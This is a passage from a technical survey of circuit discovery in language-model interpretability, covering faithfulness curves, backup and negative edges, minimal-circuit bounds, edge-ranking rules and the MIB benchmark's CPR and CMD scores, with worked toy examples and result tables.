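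The smallest circuits relative to their model come from CodeLlama-13B, and they depend on a fairly lenient measure. Bhaskar and colleagues applied Edge Pruning to a logic task in which the model evaluates expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They searched for one circuit using prompts that contained a written instruction and another using prompts that contained three solved examples instead.

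| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy, instruction | Exact match, instruction | Accuracy, examples | Exact match, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 100% | 89.25% | 100% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 90.00% | 74.50% | 79.00% |
| Examples circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 84.50% | 87.25% | 91.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 79.75% | 68.25% | 72.50% |

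With less than 0.04% of the edges, each circuit comes within three percentage points of the full model's accuracy on its own kind of prompt. But the instruction circuit gives a different answer from the model on 10% of the prompts, and the examples circuit on 8.75%. If all answers are "True" or "False", the instruction circuit got about 6.4% of its prompts wrong that the model got right, and about 3.6% right that the model got wrong. The model got 18% of these prompts wrong, so the circuit corrected about a fifth of the model's mistakes. These corrections raise the circuit's accuracy, but a circuit that reproduced the model's computation would also reproduce its mistakes.

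Guessing between two answers gives 50% accuracy, so the circuits' accuracies also look closer to the model's than they would on a rescaled axis. The instruction circuit keeps 91% of the model's advantage over chance and the examples circuit keeps 95%, similar to the values in the tail for GPT-2 Small. The CodeLlama results show that a carefully optimised circuit can recover most of that advantage on a two-answer task with a tiny share of the edges, but they don't show that a thousand edges are enough for full recovery in a large model.

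Their overlap gives a rough idea of how much further edges add. A circuit of only the 653 shared edges agreed with the model on 79.75% of the instruction prompts, and adding the instruction circuit's other 388 edges raised this to 90%. Bhaskar and colleagues don't report how many more edges it would take to reach 100%.

### Small contributions, backups and bad rankings

A long tail can have several causes. The model may really use thousands of edges that each contribute a little. It may have backups, so that edges look useless in a test although some of them are necessary. Or the search may have ranked important edges too low. An invented example with 13 edges has all of these:

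$$\text{score} \;=\; \max(a, b) \;+\; c \;+\; 0.1\,(d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_{10})$$

Each letter is 1 if the circuit keeps that edge and 0 if it doesn't. The full model scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Edges $a$ and $b$ are backups for each other, since either one is enough for the first point.

Suppose a researcher ranks the edges by how much the score drops when each one is cut from the full model. Cutting $c$ lowers the score by 1, and cutting any of the ten small edges lowers it by 0.1. Cutting $a$ or $b$ alone doesn't change the score, so both end up at the bottom of the ranking. The table compares the resulting curve with the best possible one, which starts with $a$ and $c$.

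| Edges kept | Faithfulness, ranked by single cuts | Faithfulness, best order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| 11 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ranking needs 11 edges to reach two thirds of the score, although two would be enough. It still reaches full recovery at 12 edges, which is the minimum and consists of $c$, the ten small edges and one of the two backups. (An order that takes both $a$ and $b$ early needs all 13.) A bad ranking can therefore make the middle of the curve much worse without changing where it reaches full recovery. The size at full recovery mostly reflects how many edges have any effect at all, and no search could reach full recovery without the ten small edges because their effects are real.

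ACDC does better here because it tests each edge with earlier removals in place. If it removes every edge whose loss lowers faithfulness by less than 0.5, it drops $a$, keeps $b$ because $a$ is gone, keeps $c$, and drops the ten small edges. This leaves $b$ and $c$, the best two-edge circuit.

If every edge helped by a fixed amount and the edges were ranked from most to least helpful, the gain per edge would never rise. It does rise under the bad ranking in the example, where faithfulness jumps by 0.33 at the twelfth edge. It also rises, though less sharply, in Elimadi's standard model, where faithfulness grew by 0.04 over the 7,000 edges after the first 1,000 and then by 0.07 over the next 8,000. The tail of that curve therefore isn't just small helpful contributions in the right order. EAP-IG may have ranked some useful edges too low, or harmful edges may have cancelled part of the earlier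 gains, since the ranking used absolute scores.

Backups in a trained network can be less visible than $a$ and $b$. A part that does little in a normal run may become active when another part fails, which researchers call self-repair. According to earlier studies that Elimadi cites, self-repair occurs in models of different families and sizes. One cause is the rescaling step before each part of the model, which can strengthen the remaining signals when one goes missing. Another is that later parts that normally erase some of a signal have less to erase. Either effect makes a cut edge look less important than it is.

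Bhaskar and colleagues found signs of redundancy in GPT-2 Small. For one Edge Pruning circuit on each of four tasks, they measured the damage from cutting each of the circuit's edges, both in the full model and in the circuit alone. Every edge that mattered in the full model also mattered in the circuit, but cutting some edges harmed only the circuit, as expected if the full model has substitutes that the circuit lacks. This harm was much smaller than the harm from cutting the most important edges, so backups probably weren't carrying the main part of these behaviours. They also found that circuits from different random seeds share only some of their edges, which fits redundancy but could also result from an imperfect optimiser.

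Elimadi looked for backups more directly, by disabling the main components of the IOI circuit and then testing which others had become necessary. Adding these backups gave circuits of 10 to 14 nodes, whose faithfulness was still far below 85%. The test was too small to explain why the standard model needs so many more edges to get from 90% to 95%.

The way researchers assemble a circuit from the scores can also be part of the problem. When Elimadi built the IOI circuits greedily instead of taking the top edges, EAP-IG's area on the logarithmic axis rose by 0.81. This is a large improvement, but small circuits dominate that axis, so we can't infer from it how much shorter the tail became.

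### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes the idea of backups more precise by sorting edges into three kinds of gates. Edges that lead into the same node form an AND gate if the node affects the output only when the circuit keeps all of them, an OR gate if keeping any one of them is enough, and an ADDER gate if each edge adds its own share. In the invented example, $a$ and $b$ form an OR gate, while $c$ and the ten small edges behave like an ADDER.

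Two opposite tests can distinguish these gates. In noising, the usual test, a researcher starts with a clean run and corrupts one edge. This reveals AND and ADDER edges, because losing any of them lowers the score, but it misses OR edges. In denoising, the researcher starts with a corrupted run and restores one edge. Restoring a single OR edge is enough to bring back the effect, but restoring a single AND edge does nothing. Chen and colleagues therefore build one circuit with each test, at about the same size. They classify edges that appear only in the noising circuit as AND, those only in the denoising circuit as OR, and those in both as ADDER.

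They derive from these definitions that the smallest fully faithful circuit has every AND edge, every ADDER edge and one edge from each OR gate. For instance, suppose a node adds the results of an AND gate and an OR gate, each with two edges. The graph has six edges, including the two that carry those results to the node, and five are enough for full faithfulness because the OR gate needs only one of its edges.

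They also tried three discovery methods on tiny transformers with two attention heads. On the OR gate, ACDC again kept one head and EAP found neither. Edge Pruning found one too, and which one depended on the starting values of the masks.

Chen and colleagues conclude that methods based on linear estimates can't find OR edges. This is true of EAP, which they tested, but EAP-IG should do better. Their OR gate adds the two heads' outputs, each equal to 1, and caps the sum at 1. If both outputs rise evenly along EAP-IG's path, the sum is below 1 at the first two of the five steps, so each head gets a score of 0.4. In the invented example, EAP-IG would then rank $a$ and $b$ right after $c$. It would reach two thirds of the score with two edges, but would need all 13 for full recovery because its scores don't show that one of the backups is unnecessary.

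On IOI in GPT-2 Small, the gates behaved roughly as the definitions predict. Chen and colleagues removed one or two edges into the same node, 30 times per node. For AND gates, removing a second edge made little difference, because removing the first had already disabled the gate. For OR gates, removing one edge did almost nothing. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. The OR edges into a node also tended to come from heads that earlier research had given the same role, such as detecting repeated text, while heads with different roles tended to feed into AND gates.

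Combining both tests in a single search made EAP's circuits clearly more faithful at the same size, but hardly changed those of ACDC and Edge Pruning. The comparison covered circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges on IOI, Greater-Than and a task on reflexive pronouns ("Many girls insulted themselves"). So some of the behaviour missing from EAP's circuits depended on OR edges that its ranking had missed, and one extra gradient calculation on the corrupted prompts recovered part of it. ACDC and Edge Pruning already find one edge per OR gate, which is all that faithfulness requires.

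Adding the second test also made the circuits more consistent. With noising alone, two 1,000-edge IOI circuits that Edge Pruning found from different seeds differed in about 90 more edges on average than with both tests. The gap was about 22 edges for ACDC and about 5 for EAP. This supports the view that some of the variation between circuits comes from interchangeable edges.

Backups probably don't fully explain how many edges full recovery takes. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output with every method, while AND and OR gates contributed less, in similar amounts. This is consistent with much of a circuit's faithfulness coming from edges whose effects add up, although the measurements don't show how many of those edges have small effects. The gate labels are also not fully reliable, because some ADDER edges are mislabeled as AND when the noising circuit is larger than the denoising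 one.

No combination of AND, OR and ADDER gates with positive contributions can reproduce the robust model's drop from 0.97 to 0.92, because adding an edge to any of these gates never lowers the score. The conference version of *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* acknowledges that networks may contain other gates, such as XOR, where two active edges can cancel each other.

### How small a circuit could be

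All the sizes so far are upper limits. We also need a lower limit to find out how much of a circuit remains only because the search failed to remove it. Hadad and colleagues give a method for finding one and four definitions of a minimal circuit.

A toy network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, illustrates the definitions. Its output is the XOR of six components, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The components are $v_1 = x_2$, $v_2 = v_3 = x_1$, $v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2$, and $v_6 = 0$. Since $v_2$ cancels $v_3$ and $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, the output is always $x_2$.

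| Kind of minimality | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component breaks the circuit | $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $v_1$ |

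The three-component circuit shows why testing one removal at a time isn't enough. Removing any one component changes the output, but removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves a circuit that works perfectly.

The first size at which a ranked curve reaches some level of faithfulness is minimal only in the weakest sense. If 1,000 edges reach 85% and 999 don't, the last edge was necessary in that circuit, but hundreds of the others might not be. Elimadi's figure of 16,000 edges doesn't guarantee even this, because the next smaller circuit tested had 8,000.

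Stronger guarantees that a circuit is minimal take more tests. In a graph with 32,491 edges, a binary search for a quasi-minimal circuit needs about 15 evaluations, and a single greedy pass needs 32,491. Repeating the pass until no single edge can be removed may take up to about a billion evaluations. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single greedy pass is enough for a subset-minimal circuit if the test of faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding edges to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The usual faithfulness threshold isn't monotonic. In Elimadi's robust model, the 2,000-edge circuit passes a 95% threshold, but the 4,000-edge circuit that contains it fails. A greedy search on such a model can stop at a circuit that is larger than necessary.

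Hadad and colleagues avoid this problem with a stricter test. The circuit's output must stay close to the full model's for every input in a small neighbourhood of an image, whatever values the removed neurons take within a range that nearby images can produce. Under certain conditions this test is monotonic, so a circuit that passes still passes when neurons are put back. This is because a restored neuron takes its actual value, which the test already covered.

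With a monotonic test, one can also prove a minimum size for faithful circuits. If removing a group of components from the full network breaks its behaviour, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of that group. Hadad and colleagues collect many such groups, which they call blocking sets, and compute the smallest set of components that includes at least one from each. No faithful circuit can be smaller than this set.

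In the 13-edge example, $c$ is a blocking set by itself for full recovery, and so is each of the ten small edges. Testing single removals therefore shows that a circuit needs at least 11 edges. Testing pairs adds the blocking set of $a$ and $b$, which raises the lower bound to 12. Since a 12-edge circuit achieves full recovery, 12 is the minimum.

They tried this on the digit network with 34 hidden neurons, using groups of up to three neurons and software that can prove statements about every input in a range. In some runs, an ordinary greedy pass found a circuit whose size matched the lower limit, so no smaller circuit was possible. In others, the circuit was larger than the limit. It may have been bigger than necessary, or the limit may have been too low because larger groups hadn't been tested.

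Nobody has such a limit for the language-model circuits discussed here. The digit network has 6,579 groups of up to three neurons, whereas GPT-2 Small has about 528 million pairs of edges and nearly six trillion groups of three. Comparisons between methods can only show that a circuit is larger than necessary. For example, Edge Pruning's IOI circuit of roughly 400 edges showed this for ACDC's much larger one, but nobody yet knows how many of those 400 edges are avoidable.

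## Circuits that score above the full model or get worse as edges are added

A faithfulness curve can rise above 1 and then fall as more edges are added, because some edges make the right answer less likely. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* reports values above 1 as overshoot and doesn't clip them. That seems sensible, since a circuit at 1.2 is as far from the model's score as one at 0.8.

### The negative heads in IOI

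The standard examples are the two Negative Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 Small. Wang and colleagues found them by replacing what each head sends directly to the output with what that head sends on prompts with three unrelated names. This sharply reduced the logit difference for the ordinary Name Mover Heads, which copy the right name to the output, but increased it for the two negative heads. The negative heads also attend to the names, but they lower the logit of whichever name they attend to.

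Wang and colleagues speculate that training produces heads that work against the right answer because they help the model hedge. Next-word training heavily penalises confident mistakes, so these heads would be useful over many texts even though they lower the score on IOI, where the model is nearly always right.

A circuit without negative heads can score closer to the full model than one that includes them. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one that had no negative heads and no backups for the Name Mover Heads. The simpler circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the larger one fell short by 0.46. But when they removed the same heads from the simpler circuit and the full model, the model often kept much more of its score, so the simpler circuit was clearly incomplete.

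A circuit can score above 1 even when it includes the negative heads. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) describes an IOI circuit that contains both heads and has a logit difference of 3.62, compared with 3.55 for GPT-2 Small. The corrupted prompts give −3.55, so the circuit's faithfulness is 1.01.

### An example with nine edges

An invented model has six edges that each add 1 to the score and three that each subtract 1. The full model scores 3 and the empty circuit scores 0. Signed ranking adds the six helpful edges first. Absolute ranking treats all nine as equally important, so tiny measurement differences decide the order. In this example, every third edge in that order happens to be harmful.

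| Edges kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, signed ranking | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| Faithfulness, absolute ranking | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

With signed ranking, faithfulness rises to 2 at six edges and then falls back to 1. With absolute ranking, it fluctuates but stays closer to 1, at an average distance of 0.30 compared with 0.44 for signed ranking. The signed circuit with three edges has a faithfulness of exactly 1, even though it contains only half of the helpful edges and none of the harmful ones, because the effects of the edges it leaves out happen to cancel.

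The same nine edges can also produce scores below 0. If the absolute ranking started with the three harmful edges, faithfulness would fall to −1 before rising.

### What a score below 0 means

A negative faithfulness means the circuit does worse than one with no edges. How bad that is depends on the corrupted prompts. In the IOI experiments by Hanna and colleagues, the empty circuit has a logit difference of 0.03, so a circuit with negative faithfulness gives the two names nearly equal logits or gives the wrong name a higher one. On their task of naming the country of a capital, the corrupted prompt contains a different capital, and the empty circuit gives the wrong country a logit 6.72 higher than the right one. A circuit for this task could have a faithfulness of 0.4 and still give the wrong country the higher logit.

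*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* includes a measured curve that spends a long time below 0. These are the small circuits for the conventionally trained model, ranked by absolute score:

| Edges | 1 to 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | −0.97 | −0.23 | −0.78 | −1.08 | −0.46 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.73 |
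| Greater-Than | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Elimadi thinks the negative values probably come from harmful edges that the absolute ranking includes. This could explain the fall from −0.23 to −1.08, but probably not the start of the curve. Under the usual test, a single edge can't carry information about the names from the input to the output, so a one-edge circuit should score 0, as it does on Greater-Than. One possible explanation is a mismatch in the scale. The score would be near −1 if the edges outside the circuit carried activations from prompts with the names swapped, while the zero point came from prompts that favour neither name.

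If −0.97 is the empty circuit's score, rescaling would put the lowest point at about −0.06 and the 512-edge circuit at 0.86 instead of 0.73. The curve would still rise and fall at small sizes, but no circuit would score much worse than the empty one.

### Finding what helps or finding everything that matters

Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use faithfulness for two goals. One is to find the parts of the model that improve its performance on a task, and signed ranking suits this goal. The other is to find every part with a strong effect in either direction, for which absolute ranking is better suited. Mueller and colleagues consider both goals valid but criticise studies that mix them, for example by selecting edges that help or hurt performance and then treating a higher task score as better. MIB has a separate area score for each goal.

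The case for signed ranking is that edges which lower the logit of "Mary" don't explain why the model predicts "Mary", and they take up places in a small circuit. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) makes a related argument about single neurons and attention channels. Oskin trained a model with GPT-2 Small's architecture and measured how much each of its 46,080 components directly added to or subtracted from the logit of the predicted token. The subtractions were typically 20 times as large as the net total. It took 53 components to cover 90% of the net total, but 23,971 to cover 90% of the total of absolute values.

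In the nine-edge example, the same two rules give three edges and nine. The smaller number means only that the other components' effects roughly cancel, not that they have none. Oskin also removed components and measured the ratio of the drop in the predicted token's logit to the average change in all other logits. For the top 16 components, this ratio was 5.1 with signed ranking and 2.9 with absolute ranking. The second ratio is lower because absolute ranking can include harmful components, and removing these can raise the predicted token's logit. A larger drop in that logit raises the ratio, so the test favours signed ranking almost by design. Still, it suggests that signed ranking is better for finding what supports a particular answer.

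Oskin also looked for components that specifically suppress a rival token and found none. This suggests that many negative contributions in ordinary text are less specialised than those of the Negative Name Movers, which lower the logits of the names they attend to.

The case for absolute ranking is that the model's output depends on the harmful edges too. In GPT-2 Small, the logit difference in favour of "Mary" is about 3.5, and an explanation without the negative heads gives the wrong value. Harmful edges can also be the ones of interest when the behaviour is undesirable. If a model tends to continue "The nurse said that" with "she", someone trying to reduce the bias would want to know which edges already counteract it. Hanna and colleagues add that many circuits can reach a given faithfulness, but one that is also complete should be relatively unique.

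Ranking edges by absolute score doesn't guarantee a complete circuit, because the scores may be wrong. Hanna and colleagues selected edges this way for their fully faithful circuit for hypernymy (naming categories), but they warn that it may lack important heads that lower task performance. Omitting such a head affects faithfulness more on this task because the scale is narrow. GPT-2 Small's probability difference is 0.21 on the clean prompts and −0.07 on the corrupted ones, so leaving out a head that lowers it by only 0.03 would raise faithfulness by about 0.1.

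Signed ranking is therefore reasonable for finding what produces an answer, though a score of 2 doesn't mean the circuit is twice as good an explanation. A circuit meant to explain how the model reaches its actual output has to include the harmful edges.

### Controlling the mix of signs

Researchers can also mix the two rankings. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Yaniv Nikankin, Dana Arad and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores and changed only how they built circuits from those scores. They observed that absolute ranking can select too many harmful edges, which makes the circuit less faithful. They tried three changes, separately and together.

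The first is bootstrapping, which removes edges whose sign is unreliable. When they scored the edges on ten samples of the data, 9.1% of the edges for IOI in GPT-2 Small were positive on some samples and negative on others. (This excludes edges with an average score close to zero.) To filter edges, they draw $\tau$ new datasets from the original one, with replacement, and compute an interval for each edge:

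$$\mu_e \;\pm\; 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_e}{\sqrt{\tau}}$$

Here $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the edge's scores over the $\tau$ datasets. The edge stays only if the whole interval is beyond a threshold on the side that matches its sign. If the threshold is 0 and an edge has a mean score of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05 over ten datasets, the interval runs from −0.011 to 0.051, so the edge is removed.

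A weakness of this filter is that the interval shrinks as the number of resampled datasets grows. With 100 datasets, the same edge would have an interval from 0.010 to 0.030 and the filter would keep it, although about a third of the datasets would still give it a negative score. The standard deviation over resampled datasets estimates how much the score would vary with new data, but dividing it by $\sqrt{\tau}$ gives the uncertainty in the average over resamples instead. With enough resamples, almost any edge with a nonzero average would pass a threshold of 0.

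The second change sets a minimum share of positive edges. For a circuit with $k$ edges and a minimum share $p$, the method first takes the $pk$ edges (rounded up) with the highest signed scores, then fills the remaining places by absolute score. For a four-edge circuit chosen from edges with scores of 0.9, −0.8, −0.7, 0.6, −0.5 and 0.4, absolute ranking selects 0.9, −0.8, −0.7 and 0.6, while a minimum positive share of 75% selects 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and −0.8. A minimum of 50% gives the same circuit as absolute ranking, which already selects two positive edges.

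The third change is integer programming, which searches for the best connected circuit as a whole. Greedy construction can go wrong because it decides on one edge at a time. Consider two routes through nodes P and Q:

| Edge | Score |
|---|---|
| P to output | 0.5 |
| Q to output | 0.4 |
| Input to P | 0.1 |
| Input to Q | 0.6 |

With a budget of two edges, building backwards from the output selects "P to output" and then "Q to output", and neither node receives anything from the input. An integer program compares complete circuits and selects the route through Q, with a total score of 1.0. Each edge gets a variable $x_e$ that is 1 if the circuit includes it and 0 otherwise, and the program solves

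$$\max \sum_e a_e x_e \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_e x_e \le k$$

where $a_e$ is the edge's score. Further constraints require an incoming edge for every node in the circuit except the input, and an outgoing edge for every node except the output. The minimum number of positive edges can be another constraint.

Nikankin and colleagues tested these changes on six combinations of model and task. On the validation data, bootstrapping with signed ranking raised the area under the curve in all six. Bootstrapping with absolute ranking moved the curve farther from 1 in four. A minimum positive share brought the curve closer to 1 in three cases and moved it away in the other three, even though they tuned the share for each case. Integer programming alone also helped in three. On the public test data, integer programming combined with a positive share did better than greedy construction in four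 cases, mostly by small margins.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* suggests that removing inconsistent edges and mixing positive edges with high-magnitude ones may make a circuit behave more like the whole model. The separate tests give this only limited support, since bootstrapping alone often had the opposite effect. The integer program was much better than greedy construction at finding circuits with a high total score, but the circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign that the edge scores are inaccurate, which would limit how much a better selection procedure can help. Integer programming becomes slow on graphs with many edges, so they left out the largest model in MIB.

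### Averages that hide failures

A circuit can have a faithfulness of 1 and still differ greatly from the model on individual prompts, because the differences can cancel out in the average. Suppose the model has a logit difference of 3 on each of three prompts, and the circuit has 6, 3 and 0. Both average 3, so if an empty circuit averages 0, the faithfulness is 1. But the circuit's logit difference is twice the model's on the first prompt, and on the third the circuit gives both names the same logit.

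Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found this kind of variation in the IOI circuit from Wang and colleagues. The percentage of the model's logit difference that the circuit recovered was reasonable on average but far off for many prompts, and it could vary by up to 50 percentage points within the middle half of the prompts alone. The circuit also did consistently better when the repeated name came first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John", than when it came second, a difference that is hidden by averaging over both kinds of prompt.

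A few prompts had values in the tens of thousands of percent. This can happen when the model hardly prefers either name, because the circuit's score is then divided by a number close to zero. If the model scores 5 and 0.1 on two prompts and the circuit scores 4 and 1, the circuit recovers 80% on the first and 1,000% on the second. The average of these percentages is 540%, but dividing the circuit's average score by the model's gives 98%. Dividing the averages avoids extreme values, but it almost completely hides the 1,000% result on the second prompt.

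Miller and colleagues recommend checking the worst case as well as the average. They argue that a good circuit's score should also vary little between prompts, because very high and very low scores can cancel out in the average. KL divergence is less vulnerable to this problem because it is never negative, so an error on one prompt can't cancel an error on another.

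## Area under the curve: the CPR and CMD scores

The faithfulness curves of two methods often cross, so one method can look better at 100 edges and the other at 1,000. To rank many methods on many tasks, Mueller and colleagues reduce each curve to a single number, an area. Their benchmark, MIB, has two such scores. One measures how well a method finds the edges that help with a task, and the other measures how well it finds every edge that matters.

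Let $s$ be a circuit's share of the model's edges and $f(s)$ its faithfulness. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line at 1:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(s)\,ds, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(s)|\,ds$$

The circuit size axis runs from 0 to 1, so CPR is the curve's average height and CMD is its average distance from the full model's score. A higher CPR is better, and it has no upper limit. The best possible CMD is 0.

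### Ten circuit sizes and their weights

Nobody can test every size, so MIB uses ten. (Node circuits get a place on the same axis through the weighted edge count.) Straight lines join the ten points, and the score is the total area of the resulting trapezoids:

$$\mathrm{CPR} \approx \sum_{i=1}^{9} (s_{i+1}-s_i)\,\frac{f(s_i)+f(s_{i+1})}{2}$$

Each inner point belongs to two trapezoids, so its weight is half the distance between its two neighbours. The 50% point has neighbours at 20% and 100%, so its weight is (1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.40. CMD uses the same weights, with $|1-f|$ in place of $f$. The last column of the table shows the weights these points would have on a logarithmic axis.

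| Share of edges | Edges in GPT-2 Small | Weight in CPR and CMD | Weight on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| 0.2% | 65 | 0.002 | 0.12 |
| 0.5% | 162 | 0.004 | 0.12 |
| 1% | 325 | 0.0075 | 0.10 |
| 2% | 650 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 5% | 1,625 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 10% | 3,249 | 0.075 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 6,498 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 16,246 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 100% | 32,491 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

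The CPR weights add up to 0.999, because the grid starts at 0.1%. The five circuits with at most 2% of the edges have a combined weight of 0.034, which would be 0.50 on a logarithmic axis.

The full model always has a faithfulness of 1, so the last point alone adds 0.25 to the area under every curve. A curve that stays at 0 until then has a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. Random orderings of the edges get almost exactly these scores on IOI in GPT-2 Small. On other tasks and models, their CPR goes up to 0.32. If all the smaller circuits scored 0, that would mean a random half of the edges has a faithfulness of about 0.17.

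The weights also make the scores insensitive to small circuits. Suppose one method reaches a faithfulness of 1 with 0.1% of the edges, and another stays at 0 through 1% and reaches 1 at 2%. In GPT-2 Small, the second method needs 20 times as many edges, 650 instead of 32, but its CMD is only 0.014 worse. On a logarithmic axis, its CMD would be 0.38 worse.

CMD can likewise be low even when one circuit fails badly. The 5% point has a weight of 0.04, so if the circuit with 1,625 edges had a faithfulness of 0.25 and the other nine points were perfect, the CMD would be only 0.03. A circuit with half of the model's edges would have the same effect if its faithfulness were off by just 0.075.

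### Why the two scores can't come from the same circuits

For any single series of circuits, CPR can't be further from 1 than CMD is from 0:

$$|1-\mathrm{CPR}| \;=\; \left|\int_0^1 (1-f)\,ds\right| \;\le\; \int_0^1 |1-f|\,ds \;=\; \mathrm{CMD}$$

On the left side, stretches where the curve is above 1 cancel stretches where it is below 1, while on the right side they add up. The proof also works for MIB's weighted sums, apart from the missing 0.001.

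The two scores together show how much of the distance lies on each side. CPR − 1 is the area above the line minus the area below it, and CMD is their sum, so

$$\text{area above 1} = \frac{\mathrm{CMD}+\mathrm{CPR}-1}{2}, \qquad \text{area below 1} = \frac{\mathrm{CMD}-\mathrm{CPR}+1}{2}$$

If the two scores add up to 1, none of the tested circuits overshoots.

The best-known MIB results break this inequality. For IOI in Gemma-2 2B, EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. A series with that CPR must have a CMD of at least 2.20, so the two scores come from different circuits. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* explains that the MIB code ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) follows the same rule and attributes it to Mueller and colleagues.

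This rule gives each goal a suitable ranking, but one method's row in a results table can then describe two sets of circuits. A method with good scores in both columns may therefore not provide circuits that are both strong and close to the model.

A method can also score badly on CPR but well on CMD. For IOI in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, EAP has a CPR of 0.26, slightly below the 0.28 of a random order, but its CMD of 0.15 is far better than the random 0.72. The same edge scores therefore give a fairly good ranking when sorted by absolute value, but one no better than random when sorted by signed value. An essential edge with a wrongly negative score could explain this. Signed ranking would put that edge near the end, so even a circuit with half the edges would lack it, whereas absolute ranking could put it near the front.

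The inequality also provides a quick check on other papers' tables. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), which proposes a discovery method based on the geometry of answer tokens, reports both scores for EAP-IG on several models. Most pairs, such as a CMD of 0.03 with a CPR of 0.97, could come from a single series that never exceeds 1. However, no single series could produce one of the IOI pairs, a CMD of 0.00 with a CPR of 1.50.

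### MIB's protocol and first results

CPR and CMD have an advantage over a faithfulness threshold because they use the whole curve. With a threshold, the chosen level can determine which of two models looks simpler. However, the linear axis used for CPR and CMD is also a choice, and it has considerable influence on the scores.

The fixed protocol may be even more valuable. Everyone uses the same prompts, corrupted prompts and ten circuit sizes, and a public leaderboard scores the circuits on private test data. Entrants can upload either one file of edge scores per task and model or nine separate circuits, so methods like Edge Pruning, which search again for every size, can compete with methods that produce a single ranking.

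The circuit track has these tasks:

- IOI, with new names and objects in the private test set.
- Addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, such as "What is the sum of 13 and 25?"
- MCQA, multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt. One prompt tells the model that a box is brown, then asks for its colour and offers four options.
- ARC, grade-school science questions in an easy and a challenge version.

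The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues include only combinations where the model gets at least 75% of the answers right, which leaves 12. GPT-2 Small qualifies only for IOI. (MIB also has a specially trained model with a known circuit, which gets a different kind of score.)

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* lists scores for the original MIB methods. The table shows three of these methods, with their addition and subtraction scores averaged. The node method is a version of EAP-IG that scores nodes instead of edges.

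| Task and model | CPR, EAP | CPR, EAP-IG | CPR, node method | CMD, EAP | CMD, EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 1.20 | 1.85 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.26 | 1.63 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 1.29 | 3.20 | 1.52 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 | 0.85 | 2.08 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
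| MCQA, Gemma-2 | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.71 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| MCQA, Llama-3.1 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.87 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| ARC easy, Gemma-2 | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.53 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ARC easy, Llama-3.1 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| ARC challenge, Llama-3.1 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

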